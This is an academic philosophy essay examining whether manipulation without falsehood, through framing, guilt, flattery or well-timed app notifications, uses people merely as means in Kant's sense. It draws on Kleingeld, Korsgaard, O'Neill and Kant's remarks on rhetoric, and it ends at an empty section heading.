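# Manipulation Without Falsehood and Kant's Ban on Using People Merely as Means

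## The question and the terms it needs

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that we must use humanity, in our own person and in everyone else's, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Philosophers call this the formula of humanity. Kant offered it as one version of the supreme principle of morality and allowed no exceptions to it. His standard example of a breach is a false promise, in which a man borrows money and promises to pay it back, knowing that he never will. The lender is left with a false belief, but people also steer one another without saying anything false, for example by quoting the more soothing of two equivalent figures, playing on guilt or offering a well-timed compliment. It is harder to say whether this also uses a person merely as a means, and philosophers who start from Kant's principle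 disagree about it.

### What the formula forbids

Kant used "humanity" to mean something people have, not the human species. His English editor reads it as the rational capacities to set ends, find means to them and organize them into a whole. Pauline Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, describes it as the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination. "Rational agency" is a convenient label for both. So the formula protects a person's choosing, which is what a manipulator works on.

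Kant's ban permits using people, as long as they are not used merely as means. A customer uses a waiter to get dinner, for example, and the waiter uses the customer to get tips. On the workable account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, using another person involves intentionally doing something to or with them for the sake of some end, and intending their presence or participation to help bring it about. A runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she goes by is not using him, but a politician who draws on voters' fear of crime to win support for more police spending is using them through their emotions.

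The answer then depends on what "merely" means. Someone can use a person merely as a means and still care about him, though the word can suggest otherwise. Kant's borrower might be fond of the lender, and might drop the plan at once if it threatened to bankrupt the lender, but he would still be using him merely as a means.

### Why the false promise breaks it

The borrower acts on a maxim, Kant's word for the principle that states what someone does and for what end. His maxim is roughly that when he needs money, he will borrow it and promise to repay, though he knows he never will. Kant objects that the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony with" this way of treating him, and so cannot "contain in himself the end" of the action. The lender has agreed to a loan, but the borrower is taking his money for good, and the lender has had no say in that. Telling the lender the truth would not solve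 the problem, because a lender who knows the promise is false can no longer accept it as a promise. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that he can at most pretend to accept it.

This explanation may depend entirely on the false belief. The lender cannot agree because he has the facts wrong, and someone who has them right can agree or refuse. Or perhaps the falsehood is only the borrower's method, and the real problem is that he has made the lender's decision a step in his own plan without leaving the decision to the lender. In that case, he might be able to wrong the lender in the same way without a falsehood.

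Kant's next remark counts against tying mere use to falsehood in general. He says that the conflict with the formula shows "even more distinctly" in attacks on people's freedom and property, and a robber need not tell his victim anything untrue. But this does not settle whether manipulation is mere use, because a robber takes away his victim's choice, while someone who donates after hearing a skilfully told story still chooses and may have all the facts right. She is neither in error like the lender nor helpless like the robbery victim. To count as mere use, her case would have to share whatever makes the other two count.

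Citing an authority will not settle the question. Kleingeld lists manipulation, along with deceit and misinformation, among the things that make consent spurious. This is the start of one answer, but she leaves a full account of genuine consent for another occasion. Four years later, in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), she was still defending her reading of "merely as a means" against critics.

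### Deception, coercion, persuasion

To deceive someone, on the traditional definition, is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* shows that this doesn't require saying anything false. A person can deceive by wearing a wedding ring when he is not married, by keeping silent, or, in Kant's example, by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. He can also deceive with the truth, which philosophers call paltering. Bill Clinton said, in the present tense, "There is no improper relationship", intending his hearers to conclude that there had never been one. A person can also speak truly while deceiving his listener about something other than what he says, for instance by putting on an accent. Having said nothing false is therefore a poor defense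 against a charge of deception. Some philosophers, such as Thomas Carson, widen the definition further and require only that the deceiver not believe what he gets someone else to believe. On this view, if a man has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces a friend that it is, he deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous.

Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines the body, from volitional coercion, which works through the victim's own decision, as in "Your money or your life." A threat proposes to make someone worse off unless she complies. The boundary of coercion is unclear. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers conscious of their weight, and Kiener reports an argument that the mirrors could shame obese people enough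 to be coercive. Severe enough guilt might also be coercive.

Rational persuasion means offering a person what one takes to be good reasons and leaving her to weigh them. Only some of the kinds of influence between rational persuasion and coercion are manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts with an example from roughly this middle ground. Irving wants Tonya to do X, she plans to do Y, his reasons have failed to move her, and he is unwilling to use force. He can still charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, threaten to sulk, or fix her attention on whatever about Y frightens her most. These are all recognizable as manipulation. Dressing well for a job interview and showing smokers a graphic picture of what smoking does also fall between rational persuasion and coercion, but hardly anyone would call them manipulation.

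Theorists have tried to say what distinguishes manipulation from other influences in that space. Some say that it bypasses reason, often because it is covert, meaning that the target is unaware of the influence or of how it works. This fits subliminal messages but fits nagging very badly. Others treat manipulation as trickery, which covers Iago but leaves out peer pressure. Treating it as pressure that stops short of coercion has the reverse problem. A few doubt that any definition will cover all these cases.

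The question about Kant needs only a narrower notion. Manipulation without falsehood is steering someone through her biases, emotions or attention, or by flattery, without saying anything false or intending her to form a false belief about the matter at hand. This definition leaves open whether the method is wrong. Allen Wood, a leading Kant scholar, prefers such definitions for words like "manipulation" because he thinks moral argument should point to facts about a situation rather than start from a term that already condemns it.

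### What it is, and why it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation distinguishes two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one limits the answers available to the other. For example, if every influence except reasoning and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is always wrong, then it is wrong to wear a suit to a job interview to make a good impression.

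Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, for example, Irving, an interrogator, may be justified in playing on her fears to learn where it is. A common view is that manipulation is at most pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect and so needs something weightier to justify it. Harm to the target cannot fully explain why it is wrong in that respect. Suppose that, in another case, Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her own resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. He does her good, but it still seems that he should have found another way if there was one.

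Cases like this make the Kantian explanation attractive, since it depends on how one person treats another rather than on how things turn out. But there are rival explanations. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right, and that its being manipulation adds nothing to the wrong. Kant himself recognized wrongs against other people, such as contempt, that need not involve using them. So someone can accept that the guilt trip and the timed compliment are wrong but deny that they are wrong in the same way as the false promise.

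### Four cases

A surgeon who wants a patient's consent to an operation says that 90% of patients survive it, not that 10% die. Both statements are true and each implies the other, but they affect patients differently. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than of dying. In a later experiment, reported in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both figures leaned toward surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures, while those who saw only death rates were more reluctant to choose it. That makes it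 less obvious which wording distorts the choice. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) investigates a pattern opposite to the classical effect.

The surgeon's choice of words could give the patient a false belief. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that logically equivalent statements need not be equally informative, because a listener can draw conclusions from the speaker's choice between them. The patient may hear "90% survive" as a recommendation, or as a sign that the odds are good for an operation of this kind. If the odds are in fact poor for such an operation and the surgeon is counting on that inference, she is paltering. If she sincerely recommends the operation and the odds are ordinary, the patient infers nothing false. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* goes further and denies that logical equivalence is a general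 norm of rational behavior, in which case responding to the wording may not be a bias. The example is a clear case of manipulation without falsehood only if the surgeon relies instead on "survive" being a more comforting word than "die".

She might reply that she has to present the odds one way or the other. Defenders of nudges (small, non-coercive changes to how a choice looks, meant to improve it) often make this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still may not bump a job rival out through the closing doors. A better defense is that she isn't using the patient at all if she wants only the patient's recovery. Philosophers disagree about whether a doctor who treats a patient purely for his own good uses him as a means.

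In the second case, a fundraiser tells a true story about one hungry child in a way that makes his listener feel guiltier than the facts warrant, almost as though she had taken the food herself. The child's situation is typical, so the story does not mislead her about the scale of the problem. Her guilt is still faulty by a standard that the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, under which an emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation, much as a belief falls short when it is false. The excess guilt brings a false belief with it if feeling guilty means thinking that one has done wrong. But people feel guilty about things they know are not their fault, and this listener may be one of them. She probably also knows exactly what the fundraiser wants.

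A colleague tells a speaker, "That was the best talk of the day," and a minute later asks him to take over one of her shifts. The praise is true, and she may have meant it. If there is a falsehood, it concerns her reason for speaking, since he may take the praise as spontaneous when she planned it as a lead-in to her request. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and on that view she has deceived him about her intentions, though not about his talk. Much will depend on whether her motives belong to "the matter at hand". He may also see the request coming and become more willing to agree anyway.

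In the last case, an app notifies its user that three friends have posted photos. The notification is accurate, but the app sends it at eleven at night because she tends to be lonely then and to open the app. The timing influences her, yet she may have no belief about it, and so no false one. An influence is covert if its target doesn't know how it works, but deception requires the target to believe something false. If she assumed that the notification arrived when the photos were posted, she would be mistaken, and a designer who relied on that assumption would be deceiving her even though the notification was true.

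The app also raises a difficulty that the three human cases do not. Software can try out many notifications and keep whichever bring people back, so perhaps nobody decided to target loneliness. Deception in the traditional sense requires an intention, and Kant addressed his formula to agents who act on maxims. If anyone is using this woman merely as a means, it is presumably the people who gave the software its goal without asking how it would achieve it.

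## What Kant wrote about rhetoric, flattery and ruling people through their inclinations

Kant wrote a good deal about influence that doesn't depend on lying. Between 1785 and 1798 he discussed public speaking, prudence, the passions, good manners and flattery, though he never combined these remarks into a theory of manipulation. The harshest remarks appear in a ranking of the fine arts in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), a book about beauty and about purpose in nature.

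### The orator's art

Kant ranks poetry highest among the arts and compares rhetoric with it, since both use words to stir the imagination. A poet deceives nobody, because he announces that he is only playing. The orator uses the poet's methods on people who have something to decide. He wins them over to his own advantage "before they can judge", which Kant says robs them of their freedom. Kant calls this the art of persuasion, or of deceiving by means of a beautiful illusion. He would keep it out of courtrooms and pulpits, where people's rights and their grasp of their duties are at stake.

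Kant grants that an orator's cause can be good and the resulting acts lawful, but he thinks oratory still corrupts the listeners' maxims, since people should do what is right because it is right. If a preacher uses oratorical tricks to get his congregation to feed the poor, the poor will eat, but the congregation will have given because of the tricks and not because giving was right. This objection applies only to some cases. A lung cancer patient does nothing wrong by choosing either surgery or radiation, so a surgeon who sways her with a reassuring statistic doesn't corrupt a moral motive.

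Kant gives a broader reason in a footnote. Reading the best speeches of Roman popular orators, or of preachers and parliamentarians of his own day, always gave him a disagreeable feeling of disapproval. Such speakers know how "to move people, like machines, to a judgment in important matters", which loses all its weight once the listeners reflect calmly. He defines the orator's art as "the art of using the weakness of people for one's own purposes" and thinks it deserves no respect, however good the purposes are. A speaker can meet this definition without saying anything false. The fundraiser who uses a true story to make his listener feel guiltier than she should seems to meet it. But Kant also calls the art deceitful there, and his readers disagree about how much that word matters.

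Kant thought that clear concepts, lively examples and well-chosen language influence people enough without any "machinery of persuasion". His model is Cicero's good man who is powerful in speech. This speaker knows the facts, commands the language, has a fertile imagination and cares about the true good. Kant describes him as "without art but full of vigor". So appealing to feeling is not wrong in itself. A charity worker who describes a child's hunger vividly, because that hunger is the reason to give, could meet Kant's standard.

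Serck-Hanssen, in *Kant, rhetoric, and paideia*, argues that honest speech of this kind can even contribute to moral education. A speaker can invent a character and describe his struggle with his conscience, which nobody could observe in a real person. The listeners seem to witness a moral decision, and this prompts them to reason about it for themselves. They don't have to believe anything false. Serck-Hanssen compares this to the way the moon looks larger near the horizon even to people who know that its size hasn't changed.

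Scholars disagree about how much technique Kant's honest speaker may use. Leeten (2019), in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"*, argues that Kant was attacking the rhetoric taught in German schools and universities, especially that of Johann Christoph Gottsched, who wrote the leading handbook of the time. Gottsched had already condemned "false eloquence", which persuades by reasons that only seem to prove something, and recommended a "true eloquence" that starts from valid ones. On Leeten's reading, Kant rejected both because he thought any system of rhetorical rules makes speech mechanical. Scott Stroud, whom Leeten is answering, finds in Kant the basis for a "nonmanipulative" rhetoric that educates people without coercing them. *Kant and the Moral Challenges of Rhetoric* (2025) also argues that a Kantian can accept vivid speech that makes clear to listeners what they already know,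 but warns that speech which draws on their inclinations can compromise their autonomy.

If Leeten is right, even an advocate who offers only true and relevant reasons does something objectionable when she chooses her cadences for effect. The words "without art" are good evidence for his reading. But they make Kant's standard very demanding, since a teacher who rehearses a lecture so that her students can follow it also uses technique. Kant's definition of the orator's art suggests a narrower complaint about exploiting people's weaknesses, which the teacher doesn't do when she helps her students follow an argument.

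### A broken promise or a lost judgment

Two sections before his attack on oratory, Kant compares what orators and poets promise with what they deliver. The orator announces serious business but carries it out as though he were only entertaining people with ideas. He gives his audience some entertainment he did not promise, but gives their understanding less useful work than he promised. The poet promises only play and gives the understanding more than he promised.

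Lemos (2025), in *Kant on the Deceitful Art of Rhetoric*, uses this comparison to explain the later attack. He takes Kant to understand deception as a conflict between how something seems and what a person who knew the truth about it would recognize. The orator's speech seems to offer reasoning, but anyone who understood it would recognize a performance. Because the orator intends this, Lemos describes him as making a lying promise and so treating his audience merely as means, much like the man who borrows money with no intention of repaying it.

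This reading explains why Kant calls oratory deceitful and why he thinks a good cause does not excuse it. But it requires the orator to have promised something, which he seldom does explicitly. Lemos, in *Kant on the art of the orator*, defends the claim that the orator does make a promise. This is most plausible in a courtroom, where jurors take a lawyer to be addressing their understanding. It is less clear that someone giving a toast or selling fruit at a market has promised anyone an argument. Kant's comparison also comes from a passage where he is classifying the arts rather than judging anyone's conduct, and he uses "promise" there for the poet's modest announcement too.

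Lemos's reading applies to some cases of manipulation without falsehood but not others. A surgeon who discusses an operation with a patient implicitly offers to help her think it through. If the surgeon picks the word "survive" only because it soothes, she gives less help than she offered, and the patient is mistaken about what kind of conversation they are having. The app's late-night notification involves no such deception, because it offers a piece of news and delivers it. Lemos's argument therefore covers the surgeon because she deceives her patient, and it gives no reason to think that steering someone without deception uses them merely as a means.

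Other readers think the listener's freedom to judge is what matters. Ercolini (2010), in *Kant's Enlightenment Legacy*, describes the bad kind of rhetoric as manipulative oratory that takes away the listener's ability to use her own judgment. She quotes Robert Hariman, who reads Kant as objecting that rhetoric uses illusion "to preclude judgment and deprive us of our freedom". Serck-Hanssen, too, finds the orator's technique objectionable because he aims to turn listeners into machines that accept his views automatically. These readers can point to Kant's words about machines and about winning people over before they judge. On their view, an orator who took away listeners' judgment without using illusion would do the same wrong.

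This makes it easier to extend Kant's complaint to cases without falsehood. The app's user, for example, may open it before asking herself whether she wants to. But Kant describes listeners who don't judge at all, whereas most manipulation only makes people judge less well. The people in McNeil and her colleagues' experiment still had to compare surgery with radiation. The fundraiser's case depends on how strong the guilt is. Formosa (2011), in *A Life Without Affects and Passions*, describes what Kant called an "affect" as a short-lived eruption of feeling that temporarily robs a person of the capacity for reflection. The fundraiser resembles Kant's orator if the story overwhelms the listener in this way. If it only makes her uncomfortable, applying Kant's complaint requires explaining why weakening a person's judgment is wrong in the same way as shutting it down.

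The two readings may be closer than they look. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes conviction, which rests on grounds that hold for anyone who reasons, from persuasion, which rests on something peculiar to the person persuaded. He calls persuasion a mere semblance, because that person takes her private ground for an objective one. Serck-Hanssen similarly says that the orator's listener goes wrong by taking the speaker's picture of events for the events themselves and seeing no need to examine it. So someone who loses her freedom to judge might also be making a mistake, but it could be a mistake about what supports her belief, and the belief might still be true. For example, surgery may be the patient's best option, even though the sound of a word persuaded her of it.

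### Prudence and other people's passions

In a footnote to the *Groundwork*, Kant writes more calmly about using other people. He distinguishes two senses of "prudence". Worldly prudence is skill in influencing others so as to use them for one's own purposes, and private prudence is the insight to combine all those purposes to one's own lasting advantage. Someone who has only the worldly kind, he says, is clever and cunning but on the whole imprudent. He doesn't call the skill wrong, and his own principle doesn't require him to, since it allows people to use each other. For example, a baker who puts warm bread in the window influences passers-by through an inclination, and they can see what he is doing and what he wants.

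Kant comes much closer to a condemnation in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), a book based on his lectures about human nature. He writes that getting other people's inclinations into one's power, so as to direct them as one likes, is almost the same as possessing those people as mere instruments of one's will. Someone who craves honor can be influenced through other people's opinions, someone who craves power through fear, and someone who craves money through self-interest. Kant finds in all three cravings a slavish disposition that lets another person use the craver through his own inclinations. None of this requires a lie, so the passage is probably the nearest Kant comes to saying that a person can turn someone into a mere instrument without telling him anything false.

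Still, he says "almost", and he is mainly explaining why people become so attached to having influence. He describes their skill as prudence in managing fools, which is unflattering to the people they manage. His moral criticism is of the passion itself. According to Wehofsits, Kant thinks passions are inclinations that work through maxims, and calls a person impassioned when she consistently puts her passion before other reasons to act. Kant considers passions "morally reprehensible", whether or not anyone exploits them. Formosa defends Kant's related claim that people have a duty of apathy, which requires them to strive to be without affects and passions. A person who neglects that duty may be partly responsible for being easy to steer, but this does not permit anyone else to steer her.

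The mechanism also covers only some manipulation. A man who always puts money first gives others a reliable way to direct him again and again. A patient who finds the word "survive" comforting has not made a policy of putting comfort first, and she may never respond to such a word again. The app user's case falls between the two. Her loneliness recurs at about eleven each night, which makes it useful to the designers, but she doesn't rank it above her other reasons for acting.

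### Politeness, flattery and noise

Kant did not condemn every pretense. He remarks in the *Anthropology* that the more civilized people are, the more they are actors. They show affection, respect and modesty that they do not feel, but they deceive nobody, because everyone knows not to take such gestures as sincere. He adds that people who make these gestures for long enough may come to have the feelings. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second half of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he leaves a harder case open. An author asks a reader whether he likes the book, and will take any hesitation as an insult. Kant asks whether the reader may say what the author expects to hear.

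The colleague who praises a speaker's talk before asking him to take her shift could appeal to Kant's defense of politeness. If they both regard a compliment as the usual way to begin such a request, the compliment doesn't fool him. But this would show only that she hadn't deceived him, not that she had left the decision to him.

Elsewhere in the *Anthropology*, Kant distinguishes an illusion, which persists after a person learns the truth, from a deception, which disappears when she does. He says that clothes in a color that suits the wearer's face produce an illusion, while makeup is a deception. The comfort of hearing "90% survive" may be an illusion in this sense, since a patient can know that 10% die and still feel better. It does not follow that the surgeon may rely on it, because far more may depend on whether a patient has an operation than on whether a coat suits her.

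Kant's best-known remarks on flattery are about the flatterer. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he says that someone who belittles her own moral worth to win another person's favor shows a false humility and degrades herself. This remark is part of his discussion of duties to oneself, which Bacin comments on in *Doctrine of Virtue, §§ 9-12*. It fits a groveling courtier but not the colleague, who can praise the talk without lowering herself. Kant considers the person being flattered in the *Anthropology*, where he blames flatterers and yes-men for feeding an important man's craving for honor and so ruining him. He objects there to harm and weakness of character, and does not add that the flatterer uses the man merely as a means.

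Kant also complained, less seriously, about people who take over other people's attention. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he says that music lacks "urbanity" because it spreads to neighbors who have not asked for it, whereas anyone can look away from a painting. He compares it to a man who pulls out a perfumed handkerchief and makes everyone nearby smell it. He objects equally to families who sing hymns at home, because their neighbors must either join in or give up their own train of thought. Kant says that such music interferes with other people's freedom, but he seems to regard it mainly as bad manners. The singers are not using their neighbors because, unlike an app designer who interrupts someone's evening to bring her back to the app, they are not trying to get anything from the people they disturb.

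### Respect for another person's judgment

In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, Kant connects respect with the formula of humanity, arguing that every person has a claim to respect from others because nobody may use a human being merely as a means. He names three vices that violate this duty: arrogance, defamation and ridicule. He doesn't list manipulation, but he did think people could fail in respect without saying anything false, since he counts spreading true stories that damage someone's standing as defamation. He also held that people should not tempt others into acts that their consciences will later reproach them for, and someone can do that by appealing to an inclination, without lying.

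In the same discussion, Kant says that respect extends to the way a person reasons. When someone makes a mistake, others should look for whatever truth there is in his judgment and explain how he went wrong, rather than dismiss the mistake as absurd. This lets him keep his respect for his own understanding. Kant's orator does nearly the opposite, finding the weak point in people's judgment and using it for his own purposes.

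A Kantian could use these materials to argue that an orator who exploits a weakness in his listeners' judgment to get what he wants treats them as mere instruments, because respecting people as ends includes respecting their use of their own judgment. But Kant doesn't make this argument himself. When he condemns oratory in 1790, he appeals to the listeners' freedom, their corrupted maxims and the orator's deceit, not to the formula of humanity. Lemos applies the formula by treating the orator's performance as a lying promise. Without that promise, the argument is incomplete, because a person can fail to respect someone's judgment without using him at all. A Kantian still has to explain what makes using a person's weakness a way of using that person merely as a means.

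## The view that manipulation fails the test of consent

Kant says that the lender could not possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him, and many philosophers treat this remark as a general test. On their view, one person uses another merely as a means if she uses him in a way that he is in no position to accept or refuse. The test might also explain what is wrong with exploiting a weakness in someone's judgment, since people who do that seldom ask first and often count on the other person not noticing.

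### Possible consent

The philosopher Onora O'Neill developed one version of the test in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985). She asks whether the other person could have refused, not whether he in fact agreed, because deception or manipulation may have produced his agreement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, a person can consent to a use only if he could prevent it by withholding his agreement. A customer who authorizes an expensive repair because a repairman lied about his refrigerator can't refuse the lie, since he doesn't know about it. The victim of an armed mugger knows what is happening, but the mugger will take her money whatever she says.

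O'Neill also writes that people can refuse if withholding their agreement would let them "avert or modify" the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* give the example of a victim who talks her mugger into taking only half her money. She modifies what he does to her, but she is not free to refuse. Similarly, a listener who talks a pushy fundraiser down from $50 to $20 has not shown that she could have said no.

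Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that a person can assent to an action only if he has "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". She asks us to imagine that the other person has both. If the action could then no longer be what it was, he could not have assented to it. A lie, for example, doesn't deceive someone who knows that it is a lie. Any action whose nature and effectiveness depend on another person's ignorance or powerlessness therefore fails her test, even if the victim would not have minded. A thief who steals something its owner was planning to give him still uses the owner merely as a means.

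Korsgaard supports the test by contrasting persons with tools. A person can start a chain of events by deciding to, while a tool only passes on what someone else has started. The false promiser calculates that if he promises to repay, the lender will hand over the money. He treats the lender's reason as a machine to operate, much as Kant's orator moves his listeners. Korsgaard says that any action that prevents or diverts a person from making her own decision treats her as a mere means, and concludes more generally that controlling someone by any means except an appeal to her reason does too. A flatterer also looks for a way to make someone do what he wants, and he may not need to lie.

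### From deception to manipulation

These ideas yield an argument against manipulation without falsehood:

1. If someone uses a person in a way that she is in no position to agree to or refuse, he uses her merely as a means.
2. A person is in a position to agree or refuse only if she knows what is going on and has some power to stop it.
3. A deceiver's plan works only if his victim lacks that knowledge, so anyone who deceives people to get something from them uses them merely as means.
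4. A plan to steer someone through a bias, an emotion, flattery or her attention also works only if she doesn't know what is going on or can't stop it. (This premise carries the argument from deception to manipulation.)
5. Therefore, anyone who steers a person in one of these ways to get something from her uses her merely as a means, even if he tells her nothing false.

The argument is most convincing when the target doesn't know what is happening. Consent requires knowledge, and a person can lack knowledge without believing anything false. The app's user, for example, is no more able to agree to the timing of her notification than the lender was to agree to the theft of his money. If the consent test is right, things other than a false belief can also leave a person unable to refuse.

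The colleague's compliment resembles the false promise in another way. Suppose she had said, "I'm praising your talk so that you'll take my shift." He might still take the shift, but the praise probably wouldn't soften him as she had planned. He could only pretend to be charmed, as a lender who knows a promise is false can only pretend to accept it.

But premise 4 isn't true of all manipulation. A lie can't deceive someone who recognizes it, whereas a patient who knows exactly why her surgeon said "survive" may still find the word comforting. Nagging works on people who know they are being nagged and could refuse. A defender of the argument could replace premise 4 with Korsgaard's broader principle that we may control people only by appealing to their reason. That would cover nagging, but the argument would no longer be about consent, because the person being nagged meets both of Korsgaard's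 conditions for possible assent. The argument would have to rest instead on her contrast between persons and tools, an idea that Massimo Renzo takes further.

### Actual consent

Kleingeld thinks that O'Neill and Korsgaard focus on the wrong sentence. Kant first says that the lender does not share the borrower's end, and then explains that the lender could not have shared it. On Kleingeld's reading, the borrower does wrong by using the lender without his actual consent, and the impossibility of consent merely explains why it is missing. She finds the same idea in the transcript of lectures that Kant gave while writing the *Groundwork*, where he says that a servant under contract "must also will it".

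On Kleingeld's own account, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if she uses him as a means to her ends without making this use conditional on his consent as a matter of moral principle. The consent must be genuine and actual, and it must be consent to her using him in a particular manner for her end.

The words "as a matter of moral principle" concern how the agent reasons. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner sincerely consents because he is a utilitarian and expects the results to help many people. The dictator would have used him without his consent, so she still uses him merely as a means. In her 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld says the same about a dictator who picks only willing subjects because they give her less trouble. Like the first dictator, a fundraiser who would have played on his listener's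 guilt whether or not she minded uses her merely as a means, even if she enjoys stories that make her cry.

Kleingeld and O'Neill reach different verdicts in cases where nobody uses anyone. If a man lets a swimmer drown on the maxim of never helping anyone, the swimmer cannot agree to that maxim. O'Neill's account therefore seems to imply that the man uses the swimmer merely as a means, but he isn't using the swimmer at all. Kleingeld says that the man does wrong by failing to treat the swimmer as an end.

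Kleingeld disagrees with Korsgaard about a surgeon who kills a healthy man and gives his organs to five patients. She argues that a radical altruist could consent to this without changing what the surgeon does. She infers that the action itself doesn't rule out consent, so on Korsgaard's test the surgeon wouldn't be using the man merely as a means even if the man refused. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn (2022) replies that for Korsgaard an agent's maxim determines which action the agent performs, so a surgeon who would stop if the man refused is doing something different from one who would go ahead. This reply seems right, and it matters for manipulation because two fundraisers can tell the same story in the same words while only one of them would stop if his listener objected.

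Kleingeld's remark that manipulation makes consent spurious assumes much of what a Kantian needs to show. To know whether guilt has spoiled a donor's consent, we must already know which appeals to guilt are manipulative and why they spoil it. Korsgaard's test at least offers an explanation, namely that the target lacks knowledge or power.

### The surgeon, the fundraiser, the colleague and the app

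All three accounts apply most easily to the app. Its user can ignore the notification, but she can't refuse to let the company exploit her loneliness, because she doesn't know that it is doing so. On O'Neill's account, she is therefore unable to consent. Korsgaard would agree if the timing works only as long as the user doesn't know about it. Kleingeld would ask whether the user agreed to this use of her. She may have tapped a button to allow notifications, but genuine consent requires knowing what end she is to serve and how. Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy covers its particular applications, so the company could argue that the user's permission covers the timing. But agreeing to hear about her friends' photos is hardly agreeing to let the company notify her when she is loneliest.

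The designers may say that they didn't know what the software was doing. Kleingeld discusses a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbor's well. The owner uses the neighbor merely as a means if he deliberately uses her land as a dump without asking, but if he is only negligent, he wrongs her without using her. The app's designers are in a worse position than the negligent owner, because they set out to use people's attention and are ignorant only of the method. Kleingeld also holds that an agent who is to blame for falsely believing that someone consents may still be using that person merely as a means.

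If the colleague's plan requires the speaker to take her praise as spontaneous, it depends on his ignorance, and she fails Korsgaard's test. But if the compliment is only a polite convention between them, he knows what is going on and can say no, so O'Neill has no reason to object. Neither does Kleingeld, provided that the colleague would accept a refusal because of her principles and not just to avoid an argument. Korsgaard's broader principle might still count against the colleague, since she is using his pleasure at being praised to try to get her way.

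Kleingeld might accept the defense that a surgeon who wants only her patient's recovery isn't using him. In her view, a passerby who gives an unconscious jogger CPR purely to save his life isn't using him. But the surgeon also makes her patient's feelings part of her plan. If she isn't using him, the ban as Kleingeld reads it doesn't apply, and any objection has to come from the command to treat him as an end. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that limiting the ban to cases where we use someone would limit that command in the same way, leaving us with no positive duties to people we aren't using.

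Suppose the surgeon also needs one more operation to complete a research study, so she is clearly using the patient. He knows the odds and can refuse surgery, but he can't refuse the wording, because he hears it before he can object. If the word "survive" works only while he doesn't know why she chose it, the surgeon depends on his ignorance. If it would comfort him even if he knew, he has no power over the comfort, but he still has power over the decision. Korsgaard's condition of "some power over the proceedings" leaves open which power matters. Kleingeld would at least require the surgeon to tell him about the study, since genuine consent includes knowing the end he would serve.

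The fundraiser is the hardest to condemn on grounds of consent. His listener knows that he wants money, probably recognizes that he is playing on her guilt, and can walk away. Unless the guilt overwhelms her, he meets O'Neill's condition and both of Korsgaard's. Kleingeld says that Kant's principle doesn't permit tricking an egoist into contributing to a good cause, even if the egoist ought to contribute, but this fundraiser hasn't tricked anyone. The listener agreed to give, and it is unclear whether she also had to agree to the way he asked. People who offer honest arguments don't get permission for their method either. The fundraiser has her consent if consent to "a particular manner" of use covers only what she is giving and for what purpose. If it must also cover every technique of persuasion, almost everyone who asks for anything violates Kant's principle.

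### The hypnotized driver

Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on treating persons as means, objects to possible-consent accounts with an example. A man asks a cab driver to take him to the airport, not knowing that someone has hypnotized the driver into believing he can't turn down any of the man's requests. The driver can't refuse, yet it is hard to believe that the passenger uses him merely as a means.

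Kahn answers that O'Neill and Korsgaard are concerned with the passenger's maxim, not the driver's condition. If the passenger would look for another cab when the driver objected, his maxim leaves room for refusal. Kahn thinks Kleingeld, by contrast, has to condemn the passenger, because the driver's consent isn't genuine. But her later reply to critics suggests she doesn't have to. There she describes a researcher who takes due care to obtain consent but is fooled by a test subject's identical twin, who consents in the subject's place. Kleingeld says this researcher does not use the subject merely as a means.

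This agent-centered answer helps with some cases of manipulation. A surgeon who says "survive" out of habit has no plan that depends on her patient's ignorance. A colleague who counts on her praise seeming spontaneous does have such a plan, and she isn't cleared if the speaker sees through it. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a salesman threatens to reveal that his office manager is a lesbian unless she gives him the latest sales leads. Everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she takes the threat for a bad joke and gives them to him freely. Some philosophers think he still uses her merely as a means, while others think he only shows a bad attitude.

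However, the same answer makes it harder to object to open manipulation. A fundraiser who presses hard on his listener's guilt may intend to stop if she says no, so his maxim allows for refusal just as the passenger's does.

Another repair is to say that a person uses someone merely as a means only if she has made him unable to consent. This clears the passenger and the passerby who gives CPR to the unconscious jogger. But it wrongly clears a man who assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged. It would also clear many manipulators, because they exploit weaknesses they didn't create. The app's designers, for example, didn't make their user lonely.

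### Ordinary charm and harmless secrets

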